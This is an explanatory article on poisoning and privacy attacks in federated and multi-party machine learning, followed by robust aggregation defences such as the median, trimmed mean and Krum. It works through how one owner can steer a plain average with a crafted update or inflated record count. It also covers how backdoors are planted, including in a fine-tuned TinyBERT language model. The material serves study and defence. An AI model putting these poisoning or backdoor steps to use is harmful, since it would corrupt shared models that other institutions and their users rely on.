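# Data poisoning and privacy leakage when several data owners jointly train one machine learning model

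## How several owners train one model and who can attack it

Joint training means training one machine learning model on data from several owners, who may be hospitals, banks, drug companies or people with phones. The model is a large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model's outputs fit a set of examples. Usually one organisation collects all the examples in one place. In joint training, the owners mostly keep their records on their own systems, or share them only in scrambled form, and still get a model that reflects everyone's data.

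Anyone who joins needs to ask who can corrupt the shared model and who can learn about whose records. Answering one question may not answer the other, because an owner can corrupt the model without learning anything about the other owners, and a server can extract private facts from the training traffic without damaging the model.

Owners accept these risks mainly because they have too little data alone. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes good training data as fragmented across devices and institutions, often with too little in any one place to train a robust model. Sometimes the pattern the model must detect also spans several owners' data. *Helen* (Zheng, Popa and colleagues, 2019) describes a case brought by two large North American banks. Money launderers move assets between institutions to hide their traces,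 so an accurate detector needs data from several banks, but privacy rules and competition stop the banks from sharing customer records. Five banks in Singapore are pooling transaction data in a trial for the same reason, according to *S’pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime, improve SME financing* (Chiang, 2026). A scam victim's money can pass through several banks within minutes, and each bank sees only its own part of the chain.

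### Three ways to train together

The first way relies on cryptography. Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a family of protocols that let several computers calculate a function of private inputs while revealing only the output. Many of these protocols use secret sharing. Suppose a hospital wants to store the number 12 on three servers without revealing it to any of them, and only the last two digits of any sum count. The hospital picks two random numbers below 100, say 45 and 81, and then chooses the third, 86, so that the sum, 212, ends in 12. Each server gets one of the three numbers, called a share. Even two of the shares together reveal nothing about the secret, because every possible secret fits exactly one value of the missing share.

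The servers can now calculate with numbers they can't read. Suppose a second hospital splits 30 into 67, 9 and 54. Each server adds the two shares it holds, which gives 12, 90 and 40 after dropping the hundreds. Those add up to 142, so the answer is 42. That is 12 + 30, and no server saw either number. Multiplication is harder because the servers have to exchange messages, and training takes many multiplications. Zheng and colleagues estimated that a standard training method, run in a general-purpose MPC library, would need three months to fit a linear regression for four owners with 100,000 records each and 90 fields. Their own system, Helen, did it in under three hours. Each owner in Helen first condenses its data into summaries whose size depends on the number of fields, not the number of records, and only the summaries go through the slow cryptography. However, Helen handles only linear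 models and was designed for about ten organisations. Its owners run the protocol among themselves, whereas in many other systems they split their data among a few outside servers and trust those servers not to combine the shares.

The second way is federated learning, a term Brendan McMahan and colleagues coined in 2016. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it as training in which each owner's raw data stay where they are and only narrow updates, meant for immediate combination, go to a central server. The European Union's *Tech Dispatch Federated Learning* (2025), a data protection guide, describes one round of training. The server sends the current model to the owners. Each owner trains it for a while on its own data and sends back an update, which is either the new parameters or the change in them. The server combines the updates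 into one model and sends that out to start the next round. The owners can also exchange parameters directly, without a server.

The usual rule for combining is federated averaging, which weights each owner's update by its number of records:

new parameter = old parameter + (n₁Δ₁ + n₂Δ₂ + … + n_KΔ_K) / n

Here K is the number of owners in the round, n₁ is the first owner's number of records, Δ₁ is its update, and n is the total number of records. If two hospitals with 100 and 300 records send updates of 2 and 6 for some parameter, the weighted average is (100 × 2 + 300 × 6) / 400 = 5, so a parameter at 10 moves to 15. The unweighted average would be 4. In a real model the server does this for millions of parameters or more. In the plain version, it accepts the reported record counts without checking them. If the small hospital claimed 900 records, the average would drop to 3.

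The European Union guide warns against treating such updates as anonymous data, because an attacker who analyses them may be able to infer sensitive facts even though no records are sent with them.

In the third arrangement, each owner trains a complete model alone, by any method, and the owners combine the models only at the end. They can let the models vote on every new case, or use the votes to label a fresh set of examples and train one new model on those. If all the models began from the same starting point, averaging their parameters once may also work. The owners exchange very little, and voting limits the influence of a bad participant. When five banks' models vote on whether a payment is fraudulent, one bad model changes the result only if the other four split evenly. The drawback is lower accuracy, because each model learns from only one owner's data, and the owners came together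 because none had enough data alone.

### How the data divide, and among how many owners

The owners' combined data can be thought of as one table with a row for each person and a column for each field. Two hospitals that record age, blood pressure and diagnosis for different patients hold different rows, which researchers call a horizontal split. A hospital and an insurer that record different information about the same people hold different columns, which is called a vertical split.

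Federated averaging as described above works only when the data is split by rows, because every owner then has all the fields and can train the whole model itself. In a split by columns, each owner has only some of the fields. The hospital may know who fell ill, and the insurer only who filed which claims. The owners must first find out which people they have in common, preferably without revealing their customer lists, and then exchange intermediate results during training, often for each person separately. An eavesdropper on such an exchange sees values about individuals instead of a summary of many records. Money laundering data fits neither kind of split well, because each bank holds only one end of a transfer. Averaging the banks' updates does not connect the two ends, so a detector that has to follow the money needs some way to link the banks' records, either under MPC or in a shared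 store.

The number of owners matters as much as how their data is split. Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the few-institution (cross-silo) setting, between 2 and 100 organisations train together. They are almost always online, the server can identify each one, and each can take part in every round. Their data may be split by rows or by columns. The many-device (cross-device) setting has up to ten billion phones or other devices, and their data is always split by rows. Avent and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the server picks 50 to 5,000 devices for each round, that a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds to train, and that at least 5% of the devices in a round will drop out, for instance because the battery runs low.

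An attacker's position depends heavily on whether it is one of many phones or one of a few companies. If a server draws 1,000 phones a round from a million, a given phone takes part about once in a thousand rounds, and the server has no history by which to judge it. A company in a consortium of five contributes in every round and, if all five are the same size, carries a fifth of the weight each time. But its partners know who it is and have a contract with it.

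Most of the best-known systems in use train across many devices, as Google's and Apple's phone keyboards already did by 2019. Institutions have been slower to adopt joint training. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people from hospitals, banks, software suppliers and research groups between May and September 2025 and concluded that adoption remained limited. The interviewees talked about contracts, privacy law and whether the parties could trust each other, while the 200 most-cited papers on the subject, which the study also analysed, concentrate on technical matters such as the amount of communication required.

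### Two cases from 2025 and 2026

Drug discovery is probably the best-documented recent case of joint training among institutions, although most of the documentation comes from the organiser, Apheris. Apheris supplies federated learning software and runs a network of nine pharmaceutical firms that want models to predict how a protein and a small molecule fit together in three dimensions. Public data for this is scarce. According to Apheris' *AI Structural Biology (AISB) Network*, the main public archive holds more than 240,000 protein structures, but only about 10,600 contain an approved or investigational drug. The firms hold thousands more, which they regard as trade secrets.

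Five of them (AbbVie, Astex, Bristol Myers Squibb, Johnson & Johnson and Takeda) agreed to train an existing model, OpenFold3, further on their private structures. Science News' *The AI model OpenFold3 takes a crucial step in making protein predictions* dates the announcement to October 1, 2025. Apheris' *A new operational standard for industrial federation* describes the run. Each company trained on 16 high-end graphics processors inside its own computing environment for close to a month. After every ten training steps, it sent out an update of roughly two gigabytes, and the next round could not start until all five updates had arrived. Apheris chose this schedule so that a company with faster machines would not have more influence on the model. Beforehand, the companies agreed on a common data format and quality thresholds, and each checked its own files against them. The data could not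 be inspected centrally, as the companies wanted, so nobody could check whether a partner's structures were sound.

According to Apheris' *AlphaFold is running out of data*, the companies used 20,167 private structures for training and tested on 1,056 others. The share of molecules that the model placed correctly rose from 28.9% to 46.8%, and the share of high-quality predictions of the contact area rose from 35.6% to 52.1%. Apheris also reports that the joint model beat every model trained further on a single company's data. It says attack tests confirm that its models do not leak sensitive information, but gives no figures. Four firms, three of them from the first group, have since begun a second project on how tightly molecules bind to their targets.

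Joint training to detect payment fraud is at an earlier stage. Swift is a cooperative that carries payment messages between more than 11,500 financial institutions. In September 2025 it announced the results of experiments with 13 of them (Swift, 2025). A federated model was twice as effective at catching known frauds as a model trained on one institution's data. But the ten million transactions were artificial, so the result depends partly on how easy the generated fraud was to detect. Swift planned a second phase with real transactions.

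### Who can attack, and with what

In federated learning an attacker can stand in any of four places.

| Attacker | What it sees | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | Its own records, and the shared model in each round it joins | Its records, its update, the record count it reports |
| Several owners in collusion | Everything that each of them sees, side by side | A larger share of every average |
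| The server | Each owner's update, unless a cryptographic protocol hides the single updates | The combined model, the choice of owners for a round, the model each owner receives |
| A user of the finished model | The model's answers, and its parameters if the owners release them | Only the questions it puts to the model |

One person or firm can have several of these roles. In the drug project, every participating company receives the finished model, so each owner is also a user with full access.

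An owner can sometimes work out another owner's update without access to the server, as the two hospitals from before show. The smaller one knows that it sent an update of 2 with a weight of 100, and it sees the shared parameter move by 5. If it also knows that the other hospital has 300 records, it can calculate the other's update as (5 × 400 − 2 × 100) / 300 = 6. In a larger group, one owner can learn only the combined update of all the others, but if all the owners except one collude, they can use the same subtraction to find the last one's update exactly.

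Attackers also differ in how far they will go. An honest-but-curious participant follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from what it sees, while a malicious one may depart from the protocol or choose its inputs to do harm. *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), which proposes a protocol for combining updates securely, applies this distinction to the server. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but also studies the users' models. A malicious server may send different parameters to different users and infer things about their data from how the updates differ. The paper also allows for users who collude with each other or with the server.

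Much of the early work on secure training assumed that data owners might try to learn about each other's data but would still follow the protocol. The banks that spoke to Zheng and colleagues weren't comfortable relying on competitors' good behaviour to keep their data secret. The researchers therefore designed Helen on the assumption that all owners but one may be malicious and working together. For example, if seven medical organisations train a model to predict flu outbreaks and six collude against the seventh, the six learn nothing about its patients beyond what the final model reveals, as long as the seventh follows the protocol.

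That guarantee covers the calculation but not the data used in it. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Helen does not stop a malicious owner from choosing a bad dataset to change the result. An owner who supplies false patient records and then follows every step correctly has broken none of Helen's rules, but the other six get a model trained partly on those records.

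## Faulty and malicious contributions to the shared model

An owner can also supply false patient records by mistake. Its software may save the wrong diagnosis code, or a clerk may enter a blood sugar level in the wrong unit. If these records happen to match the ones an attacker would have written, training on them has the same effect. But an honest owner corrects a mistake once someone points it out, while an attacker looks for whatever does the most harm and tries something else when a check catches the attack.

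### Two methods and three aims

In data poisoning, a malicious owner chooses or alters its training records and then trains on them exactly as the protocol requires. In update poisoning, it forges the model update it sends. As *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) explains, a forger can do anything a data poisoner can, because it can always send the update that poisoned records would have produced. But poisoned records are easier to supply and harder to detect than forged updates.

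*Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to poison records. The simplest is label flipping, such as an owner marking fraudulent payments as legitimate. If someone certifies the labels, an attacker can leave them correct and alter the inputs instead. For example, the attacker can change a photograph so slightly that a person sees no difference, but the network processes it much as it would a picture from another class. Training on such pictures makes the network less able to tell the two classes apart.

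Attackers have different goals. Some want to lower the model's overall accuracy, sometimes until it is unusable. Others want wrong answers only on chosen inputs, such as payments from one company. A backdoor makes the model give a wrong answer only when the input contains a trigger that the attacker chose, such as a coloured square in the corner of a picture. An attacker may also poison a model to make other owners' records easier to expose.

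Damage to the model's overall accuracy is the easiest to notice, since anyone who tests the model can see it. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on factory inspection systems designed to limit this damage. The attackers train an image generator on deliberately mismatched pictures and labels until it produces pictures of one class labelled as another. Owners who train on these pictures teach the shared model to confuse just those two classes. The attack's success rate was on average 83.97% higher than that of earlier methods, and accuracy on the main task fell by less than 8.87%. A factory that knew what accuracy to expect would still notice a loss near the top of that range.

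### What honest mistakes do

Random mistakes in the training data can do little harm. Suppose 10% of the yes-or-no diagnoses in the records are wrong at random. If 70% of the patients with certain symptoms are ill, 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 30% = 66% will be recorded as ill. If 30% are ill, 34% will be recorded as ill. The model's risk estimates move towards 50% but stay on the correct side of it, so with enough data its yes-or-no decisions hardly change.

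Consistent mistakes don't cancel out in this way, and one participant's mistake can spoil the model for everyone, including that participant. Suppose five hospitals each fit a simple model in which a patient's risk score is the blood sugar level times one parameter. Four hospitals measure in milligrams per decilitre and find a parameter of 0.01. The fifth measures in millimoles per litre, each equal to about 18 milligrams per decilitre, so it finds 0.18. The average of the five parameters is (4 × 0.01 + 0.18) / 5 = 0.044. A patient with a level of 100 milligrams per decilitre should get a score of 1.0, but the averaged model gives 4.4 at the first four hospitals and roughly 0.25 at the fifth, where the same level reads about 5.6.

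A common data format, such as the one the drug companies in the OpenFold3 project agreed on, prevents this if every owner applies it correctly. Each hospital could also rescale its own measurements by subtracting their mean and dividing by their spread, so that the choice of unit no longer matters. However, rescaling also removes real differences between hospitals. If one of them treats mainly diabetics, its patients' high levels would look normal.

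### One owner controls a plain average

An attacker can move the average further than any unit error, and to a place of its choosing. Suppose five owners of equal size send updates for one parameter, and four of them send 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0. The fifth wants the average to be −1, so it sends −9:

(1.0 + 1.1 + 0.9 + 1.0 − 9) / 5 = −5 / 5 = −1

When updates are combined by a plain average, one malicious owner can set the result to any target, however many honest owners take part. The attacker multiplies the target by the number of owners and subtracts the sum of the others' updates. With five owners, a target of −1, and other updates that sum to 4, it submits 5 × (−1) − 4 = −9. It can do this for every parameter in the model.

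The attacker needs only a rough idea of what the others will send. If it guesses that their updates will add up to 4.5 when they actually add up to 4.0, it sends −9.5 and the average comes out at −1.1. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) shows how to make the guess. The attacker works out the others' combined update from the last round, as any owner can, and assumes that they will send the same again. The paper proves that, for fairly simple models trained in small enough steps, this brings the shared model all the way to the attacker's target.

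An update of −9 stands out among four updates close to 1. Under plain federated averaging, the attacker can send a less conspicuous update if it also exaggerates its record count. Suppose the four honest owners have 100 records each and the attacker claims 1,600. The attacker then has 80% of the weight and needs to send only −1.5 to bring the average to −1, because 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.

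### Can poisoned records do as much as forged updates?

An owner can send −9 only if it controls the training software, or at least what leaves its system. If the software is tamper-proof, a dishonest owner can only choose its training records.

In the simplest case, each owner's update is the mean of its records, and the shared model is the average of five updates. If the other four updates average 1, the fifth owner can pull the shared average down to −1 just by filling its dataset with values that average −9. If the software checks the records and accepts only values between 0 and 2, the fifth owner can pull the average no lower than 0.8, but an owner who bypasses the software and forges its update can still reach −1.

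In 2022 Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that poisoned records can match forged updates for a whole class of models. They studied a form of federated learning in which each owner keeps a model of its own, and a penalty keeps these models close to a shared one. As the penalty grows, this turns into ordinary federated learning with one model for all. The theorem says that if forged updates can bring the shared model to some target, a suitable dataset can bring it as close to that target as the attacker likes. It depends on several conditions:

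- The loss, which measures how badly a model fits the data, is convex, meaning that it has a single valley with no separate dips where training could get stuck.
- The size of the training steps stays constant, and the forged updates settle down to a fixed value over time.
- An owner who supplies enough honest data will end up with the model that those data reflect, whatever the other owners do.

The proof works backwards from the forged updates. Once these updates have settled, the attacker looks for a local model for which an honest participant would send the same update. The attacker then invents many inputs and labels them with this model. By the last condition, training on enough of these records recovers the local model, which pulls the shared model to the target just as the forged updates did.

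In a test on handwritten digits, ten honest owners had 6,000 images each, and an attacker tried to make the shared model classify every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. The attack succeeded with 2,000 invented images, about 3% of the total. These images contained pixel values that no real picture has. A version restricted to valid values also worked but needed far more images, so checking for invalid values makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

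Deep neural networks don't meet the conditions. Their loss isn't convex, and many sets of parameters can describe the same network, so the data don't determine a single set. Farhadkhani and colleagues could extend their result only to an attack on the last layer, with the other layers fixed.

*Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) closed part of this gap with experiments on whole networks. The attacker designs a harmful forged update, then searches for images whose honestly computed update comes close to it. With as little as 1% of such images in the training data, an image classifier did no better than random guessing. Poisoned images were still less effective overall than forged updates. Each image consisted of 3,072 numbers, far fewer than the parameters of a typical network, so many forged updates have no matching image.

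This attacker also had the unusual advantage of seeing the current model at every step, so it could tailor new poisoned data to it. A consortium could prevent this by having every owner commit to a dataset before training starts. In ordinary federated learning, however, each owner receives the current model, and nobody else can see whether that owner trains on the same records as in the last round.

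Two theoretical papers compare the worst that either method can do when the server already uses robust aggregation, meaning a rule whose result a limited number of bad updates cannot move far. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, found that the smallest achievable training error is of the same order in both cases. They also worked out what happens when f of n owners have entirely corrupt data and each of the others has b bad records out of m. Apart from constant factors, the error is then

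(f / n) × (ζ² / μ) + (b / m) × (σ² / μ)

Here ζ² measures how much the owners differ from one another, σ² measures how much a single owner's records vary, and μ describes the shape of the loss. If one owner in ten is entirely corrupt, f / n is 0.1, and if 10% of every owner's records are bad, b / m is 0.1. The corrupt owner does more harm if the owners differ greatly, as hospitals with different patients do. The formula covers the worst possible records, so it also bounds the harm from honest mistakes under such a rule. The first term covers a hospital that uses the wrong unit throughout, and the second covers scattered typing errors.

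A model that fits the training data well can still fail on new cases, and forged updates are worse than poisoned data in this respect. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2025) measures how much the finished model can change when a single honest record changes. A model that depends heavily on single records may do much worse on new cases than in training. For convex losses and a leading robust rule, f poisoned datasets among n owners add a term of order f / (n − f) to this sensitivity. Once f is at least a third of n, forged updates can add a term of order √(f / (n − 2f)). With 100 owners, a rise from 40 bad ones to 49 increases the first expression from 0.67 to 0.96 and the second from 1.4 to 4.9.

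This is because a forger can watch the training and change its messages in response to a particular honest record, while a poisoner must choose its data at the start. Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound for cases where fewer than a third of the owners are dishonest, so their result doesn't settle the case of one dishonest bank among five.

These results make tamper-proof training software worth having, especially for deep networks, but an owner who can freely choose its records is still dangerous.

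### False patterns in useful data

Hayes and Ohrimenko (2019), in *Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, tested a simple rule that might keep out bad data, in which each party accepts the joint model only if it makes fewer errors than the model that party trained alone. A trusted server pooled the data from ten parties, trained the joint model and applied the rule before giving it to each party.

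The attacker in their study supplies mostly useful data but adds a false pattern. In their example, a bank wants competitors to turn away good customers. It alters some of its records so that they show applicants from a particular group being rejected. The joint model learns to associate that group with rejection, the other banks refuse such applicants, and some of them may become customers of the dishonest bank.

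In the experiments, the attacker could change records at only one of the ten parties. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's chosen answer for test records with the chosen feature.

| Data | False pattern | No contamination | 5% of all records contaminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal records | Black people have little education | 0% | 22% |
| Credit card customers | Single men default | 11% | 23% |
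| Newsgroup posts | Posts with the word "Computer" are about baseball | 0% | 37% |
| Newsgroup posts | Posts with the word "BMW" are about baseball | 0% | 38% |

Each party held a tenth of the data, so the attacker had to change half of its own records to alter 5% of the total. The joint model was still more accurate overall than the parties' own models, so the server released it to everyone. The model would have learned the same false pattern if faulty software, rather than an attacker, had changed the same records in the same way.

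Simple checks did not reliably reveal the contamination. Hayes and Ohrimenko measured accuracy for each class, compared the parties' data statistically, and retrained the model with one party left out at a time. Each method depended too much on the type of data, gave unreliable results, or required too much computation.

A more successful defence adds a second model, trained to predict from the first model's answer which party a record came from. The first model learns to do its task while making this prediction as hard as possible. A pattern that appears in only one party's data would help identify that party, so the training discourages the first model from using it. On the personal records, this reduced the false pattern's effect even when the attacker had spread contaminated records over seven of the ten parties.

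However, a pattern found at only one party may be real. A hospital that specialises in a rare disease has data unlike anyone else's, which may be why the others want it to join. Hayes and Ohrimenko tested this by dividing the personal records among nine parties by occupation, and accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 70.9%. But they acknowledge that a model can't always be both accurate and independent of where a record came from.

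An attacker can do harm even with records that are all possible and correctly labelled. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2018), in *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering*, studied a setting in which m parties take turns publishing training records and an attacker controls k of the parties. At each of its turns, the attacker draws a genuine record and simulates the rest of the training. If the simulated model makes the mistake the attacker wants, the attacker publishes the record. Otherwise, it usually tries again with another record. Inspecting records one at a time could not catch this, because each of them might have come from an honest party.

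Their Theorem 2.4 says how much the attacker can achieve. The number p limits how far its choices may depart from honest sampling, so at p = 0.5 at least half of its records are in effect still honest, and at p = 1 it may choose freely among possible records. Let q = p × k / m, and let e be the chance that training without an attack produces a model that gets a certain test case wrong. According to the theorem, some attack raises this chance to at least

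e + q × (1 − e)

minus an amount that the attacker can make as small as it likes with more computation. The theorem assumes that the attacker can sample from the honest parties' data distributions, that it chooses its k parties before training starts, and that the published records fully determine the model.

As printed, this bound can't be right in general. If no possible set of honest records leads to the mistake, then e is 0, and an attacker who publishes only possible records can't cause the mistake either. Yet the printed formula gives the mistake a probability of q. The paper's derivation supports a smaller increase, from e to e^(1 − q). With one dishonest bank in five and p = 1, q is 0.2. A 10% chance of getting a particular payment wrong then rises to about 16%, rather than the 28% given by the printed formula, and a 1% chance rises to 2.5%.

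The theorem guarantees much less to an attacker who wants to raise the model's average error. That error rises by at least q / 2 times the variance of the model's error rate across training runs. If the error rate typically varies by two percentage points, the variance is 0.0004, and the guaranteed increase for one bank in five is only 0.004 percentage points. Genuine records mainly help an attacker cause errors in cases that the model could have got wrong anyway.

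### Backdoors

A backdoor requires more than a small change to the model, because the model has to learn something that no honest data would teach it. If the attacker trains on examples with the trigger and sends an ordinary update, the other owners' updates dilute the effect. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a way around this in *How to Backdoor Federated Learning*, one of the earliest papers on the subject. In their method, the attacker enlarges its update until it dominates the average, according to *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

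The arithmetic is much like that of the owner who sent −9. Suppose ten owners of equal size take part in a round. The attacker trains its copy of the model on a mixture of normal examples and examples with the trigger until the copy behaves as intended. It then subtracts the current shared model from this copy, multiplies the difference by ten and sends the result. Averaging divides it by ten again. Late in training, honest updates tend to be small and partly cancel out, so the new shared model is very close to the attacker's without the attacker having to guess what the others will send.

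The server can easily spot such a large update unless the system uses secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of all updates. Later attacks rely less on size. One splits the trigger into pieces, and several owners each teach the model one piece. Another, Neurotoxin, concentrates on parts of the network that honest training rarely changes, so that the backdoor lasts after the attacker leaves. Edge-case attacks replace the artificial trigger with unusual natural inputs that rarely appear in anyone's training or test data. Researchers generally count these as backdoors too.

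### The argument that poisoning is a minor threat

Companies run federated learning even though one owner can do all this. In *Back to the Drawing Board* (2022), Shejwalkar and colleagues argued that research had exaggerated the danger to systems in use. Chen and colleagues took up the argument in March 2026 with new tests. It rests on several premises, some of which hold up better than others.

One premise is that an attacker can control only a few participants. Forging updates from phones requires breaking into them or tampering with their software, which is expensive on a large scale. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the attacker controls between 1% and 10% of the devices, while some earlier studies assumed 20% to 50%. The lower range is reasonable for forged updates, but anyone who can open an account may be able to supply poisoned data, and accounts are cheap. Farhadkhani and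 colleagues noted in 2022 that Facebook had removed billions of fake accounts in a single year.

Another premise is that random selection keeps attackers out of most rounds. Many earlier experiments instead had a fixed number of attackers in every round. Chen and colleagues calculated that if the server picks ten of 100 devices per round, an attacker would have to compromise 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round. That figure is correct if the server may pick the same device twice in a round, but if it picks ten different devices, the attacker needs 69.

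The calculation shows that those experiments were unrealistic, but it doesn't show that attackers need so many devices. An attacker who can wait doesn't need enough compromised devices to be selected in every round. If ten out of 100 devices are compromised, at least one will be selected in about two thirds of rounds. Four or more will be selected together in only 0.8% of rounds, but that is still about four times in a training run of 500 rounds and 16 times in a run of 2,000.

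Some attacks have to last for several rounds. Chen and colleagues put the chance that the server picks an attacker five times in a row at 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, but this figure applies to one particular device. If ten compromised devices work together, the chance that at least one of them is present in each of five given rounds is about 13%.

How attacks perform under realistic device selection matters more, and Chen and colleagues tested this. They simulated 100 devices with ten picked per round, made 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% or 10% of the 100 malicious, and gave the devices different data, computing power and connections. Training ran for 500 rounds on text and tabular data and 2,000 rounds on images. The server used federated averaging with no defence against poisoning. To avoid counting brief successes, the researchers averaged each backdoor's success rate over the last tenth of the rounds.

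Several backdoor attacks worked almost perfectly on many of the datasets in idealised conditions, but results varied widely in realistic ones, and more malicious devices didn't always help the attacker. On hospital records from Texas, the edge-case attack remained effective at every share of malicious devices, while three others did much worse. On shopping records, the split-trigger attack did well at one particular share, but the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs collapsed at the same point.

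The method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues did badly on both datasets. However, Chen and colleagues ruled out enlarged updates as unrealistic because such updates damage ordinary accuracy. If they applied this rule here too, they removed the step that makes the attack work.

Jointly fine-tuned language models were among the more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues had the devices fine-tune TinyBERT, a pretrained language model, to sort film reviews by sentiment and news articles by topic. Several backdoors still succeeded at high rates under realistic conditions, and the strongest barely reduced ordinary accuracy. TinyBERT is far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, and it only had to choose between a few categories. This kind of test can't measure the many other things a backdoor could do in a model that writes text or uses tools.

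These results also show that a successful attack is not always noticeable. Regular accuracy tests would have caught the split-trigger attack on shopping records but missed the edge-case attack on hospital records and the best attacks on text.

The argument is probably strongest for general damage, which is easier to notice. Chen and colleagues also built a range of attacks that cause general damage into their test software, but they left the results out of the paper because they were incomplete, so their measurements support conclusions only about backdoors.

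Built-in defences against faulty or malicious updates appear to be uncommon. Chen and colleagues surveyed 14 federated learning platforms, nine from industry and five from universities. All of them offered federated averaging, but only three, from IBM, Alibaba and the makers of Flower, listed any robust aggregation rule. The survey covers what the software offers, so a company may have added its own safeguards. But four of the nine industrial platforms supported secure aggregation, which prevents a server from checking individual updates for suspicious ones unless it uses further cryptography.

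Sceptics have good reason to doubt the more dramatic claims about attacks on large networks of phones, because a small group of attackers can't count on taking over the model and some well-known attacks fail under realistic conditions. But if the network has no defence, an attacker who controls a few percent of the devices can sometimes plant a lasting backdoor that ordinary tests would miss.

### When a few institutions take part in every round

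Much less of the argument applies to a consortium of five companies. Random selection offers no protection there, and one dishonest company would hold a fifth of the weight, twice the largest average share that Chen and colleagues gave their attackers. A four-in-ten presence would require compromising 71 phones out of 100, but only two companies out of five. Researchers have also studied smaller shares, including an attack by one owner in twenty in the tests of SafeNet, a defence for joint training.

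Breaking in is also less of an obstacle. A dishonest member already controls its own data and often, as in the OpenFold3 project, the computers that train on it. An outsider would have to hack only one member, though a drug company's systems are presumably harder to get into than a phone.

A consortium relies on its contract instead. A company caught sending forged updates could lose its partners and end up in court. This deters attacks only if the others can prove what happened. An update of −9 would be hard to explain, but poisoned records are easier to explain away. As Farhadkhani and colleagues pointed out in 2022, a participant can always claim that its unusual data are genuine, and sometimes this will be true.

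Members' self-interest helps protect the joint model from general damage, because a company that ruins the model also loses the benefit of it. It helps less against an attack like the one in Hayes and Ohrimenko's example, because the bank knows about the false pattern and can correct for it while its competitors turn away good customers.

Deterrence also does not prevent honest mistakes. A company that records a measurement in the wrong unit does so unintentionally, so a contract cannot deter it. The error then affects every training round until somebody finds it.

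## Combining contributions so that a few bad ones cannot decide the result

A server that cannot inspect the owners' records can still limit how far a few bad updates move the result by combining the updates with robust aggregation instead of a plain average.

### The median, the trimmed mean and Krum

In the earlier example, four honest owners sent 1.0, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.0 for one parameter, and an attacker sent −9. The honest average is 1.0, but the average of all five is −1.

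The median is the middle value after sorting. The sorted values here are −9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, so the median is 1.0. It would still be 1.0 if the attacker sent −9,000,000 instead of −9.

The trimmed mean drops the f lowest and f highest values and averages the rest, where f is the number of bad owners the rule is meant to withstand. With f = 1, it drops −9 and 1.1 and gives (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) / 3, or about 0.97. The result is slightly low because the rule also dropped the honest value 1.1.

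The server applies these two rules to each parameter separately. A third rule, Krum, compares whole updates and returns one of them unchanged. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) analyse a version of Krum in *Fixing by Mixing*. For each of the n updates, the server adds up the squared distances to the n − f nearest updates, including the update itself, and then returns the update with the lowest total. In the example, the total is 0.02 for 1.0, 0.06 for 0.9 and 1.1, and about 298 for −9, so Krum returns 1.0.

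### An exact definition

Allouah and colleagues also give a definition that covers all three rules. Suppose n owners send updates x₁ to xₙ and at most f of the owners are bad. A rule F is robust, with coefficient κ, if every group S of n − f updates satisfies

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄‖² over the updates in S)

Here x̄ is the average of the updates in S, and ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector. The condition is that the squared distance from the result to the group's average is at most κ times the variance within the group. It has to hold for every group because the server doesn't know which one is honest. If at most f owners are bad, at least one group of n − f is entirely honest, and the result must be close to that group's average.

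In the example, the honest updates have a variance of 0.005. The plain average differs from their mean by 2, so its squared error is 4, or 800 times the variance. A more extreme attacker could make this ratio arbitrarily large, so no κ works for the plain average. The trimmed mean's squared error is about 0.0011, or 0.22 times the variance.

The next table gives the values of κ that Allouah and colleagues proved, where r = f / (n − 2f). These are worst-case guarantees, so lower is better, and a rule will often perform better than its guarantee.

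| Rule | κ | One bad owner in 5 | One bad owner in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 4(1 + r)² | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 6r(1 + r) | 2.7 | 0.06 |
| Krum | 6(1 + r) | 8.0 | 6.1 |
| Limit for any rule | r | 0.33 | 0.01 |

The trimmed mean's guarantee improves greatly as the share of bad owners falls, while the other two barely improve. To see why, suppose that 50 honest owners send −1, another 50 send 1, and a single attacker sends 1. The honest average is 0. The median is 1, because 51 of the 101 values are 1. The trimmed mean drops one value at each end and averages the rest, which gives about 0.01.

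### Why no rule works once half the owners are bad

Suppose four owners take part, two send 0 and two send 1, and the server is meant to withstand two bad owners. The groups in the definition then have two members. The two zeros form a group with no variance, so the rule must return exactly 0. The two ones form another such group, so it must also return exactly 1, and no rule can return both values.

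Allouah and colleagues apply this argument to any number of owners when half or more may be bad. The server receives the same four numbers whether the zeros or the ones come from attackers, so no calculation on those numbers alone can show which. The server would need outside information, such as a trusted dataset of its own.

A consortium of five can therefore withstand at most two bad members, and a project between two companies has no such protection against either company.

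### When an honest owner is the outlier

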